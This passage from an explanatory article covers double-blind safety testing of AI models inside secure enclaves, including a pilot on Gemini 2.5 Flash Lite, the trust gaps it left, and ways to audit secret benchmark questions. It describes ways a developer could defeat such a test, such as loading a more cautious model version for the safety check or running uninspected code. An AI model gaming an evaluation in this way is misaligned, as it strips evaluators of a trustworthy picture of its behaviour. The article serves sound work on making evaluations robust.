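4. If their programs have to fit closely together, each can upload a dummy model or a dummy set of questions for the other to practise on.
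5. Each party uploads its real material and its code. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

The blacked-out code is the difficult part, because neither side can approve what it can't read. The designers respond that even the most secret program consists of simple operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that reveal nothing by themselves. A tool checks that the hidden parts call only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows the hidden code can't leak its questions, without knowing what the code does.

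The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, used reserve prompts from AILuminate on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that handled the uploads and approvals.

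An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. It showed that the system worked, but it involved no real secrets. In the 2026 pilot, both sides had secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues didn't publish Gemini's scores, so the pilot tested the procedure rather than the model.

If the method proves secure, a custodian could use a question many times without exposing it. The bank of 2,000 questions that lasted ten single-use tests could last much longer. But developers could still learn from repeated scores, and the questions could become too easy.

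An enclave could also make a closed model usable as a reference. The developer would keep the weights, and software in the enclave would compute their hash at each test so a laboratory could confirm they hadn't changed. The developer would still have to preserve the file and be willing to load it.

### What the pilot left to trust

An enclave still requires some trust. Trask and colleagues say that its protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and AVERI and Singapore were hiding their prompts from Google. Running the enclave in another company's cloud would separate these roles.

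Google also helped check the set-up, through services that signed and verified the attestation report. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version that ran and compare hashes, because each build includes a private signing key. The paper acknowledges that this requires placing more trust in Google.

The check on hidden code was also incomplete. To pass it in full, Google would have had to rewrite the model's software using only open-source components, which the team judged to be too much engineering for this project. Some code therefore ran without anyone outside Google inspecting it or confirming that it used only approved operations, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. The evaluators were well protected against an accidental leak, which is probably the more common danger, but less protected against a developer determined to cheat.

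The computational overhead was less than 5 per cent. Legal agreements, code review and coordination between the organisations took most of the effort. A custodian that tests dozens of models a year couldn't repeat that work each time, so it would need standard contracts and a standard set of approved software.

Larger models raise the cost further because the biggest ones need many machines with encrypted connections between them, whereas Flash Lite fitted on one chip. Agents would be harder still to evaluate if their tasks need the live web, since the enclave's security depends on restricting what can leave it.

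An enclave also can't show by itself that the model inside is the one customers use. A developer could load a more cautious version for a safety test. The evaluator could ask both the enclave's model and the public service ordinary public questions and compare the answers, which would catch a crude substitution.

The organisations involved had some ties to the AI industry. Half of the paper's 30 authors are affiliated with Google. OpenMined thanks Google, Microsoft and Meta for early funding, and The Decoder reports that employees of AI companies contributed to the $7.5 million that AVERI raised. These ties don't make the result wrong, but a security team without them should try to break the system before custodians rely on it. CAISI might be able to arrange this test, since NIST has announced a research agreement between the centre and OpenMined.

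### Can anyone check a secret question?

Better secrecy strengthens an old objection, that outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't read. The engineers who found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified could read the tasks. A developer that does badly on a secret test can't point to the question it thinks is unfair.

One reply is an outside audit, in which experts who have signed confidentiality agreements read a random sample of the questions on the custodian's premises and publish only the error rate. If they checked 100 items and found no errors, the true rate would probably be below 3 per cent, which still allows up to 60 faulty items in a bank of 2,000. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, they would have to check about 300 items without finding an error. If they found five errors in 100 items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. Someone other than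 the custodian should choose the auditors. DualChem's expert reviewers were a useful safeguard, but they were involved in making the test.

The custodian can also search for suspicious questions without showing them to anyone, by looking for those that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones. This pattern often means the answer key is wrong. The search won't find a question that is clearly worded and correctly marked but tests the wrong thing.

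Publishing sample items helps outsiders judge a test's style and difficulty. The samples are poor evidence of the test's error rate if the custodian picks the best questions, so an outsider should choose them at random. Publishing an item also permanently removes it from the secret bank.

Publishing questions when they are retired allows the fullest check, because anyone can then examine them. This check comes late, but a custodian that retires 200 of its 2,000 questions each quarter can publish the first batch after three months. If it drew that batch at random, the error rate that outsiders find also estimates the error rate in the questions still in use. The custodian can remove the faulty questions and recalculate old scores if it kept each model's answers. Enclaves would weaken this safeguard if custodians took them as a reason never to retire questions, so it would be sensible to retire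 some on a fixed schedule even when nobody has seen them.

Together, these measures answer most of the objection for ordinary subjects such as mathematics or programming, but they work less well for dangerous ones. A custodian can't publish sample or retired questions about making chemical weapons, so the public would have to rely on a few auditors with permission to read them.
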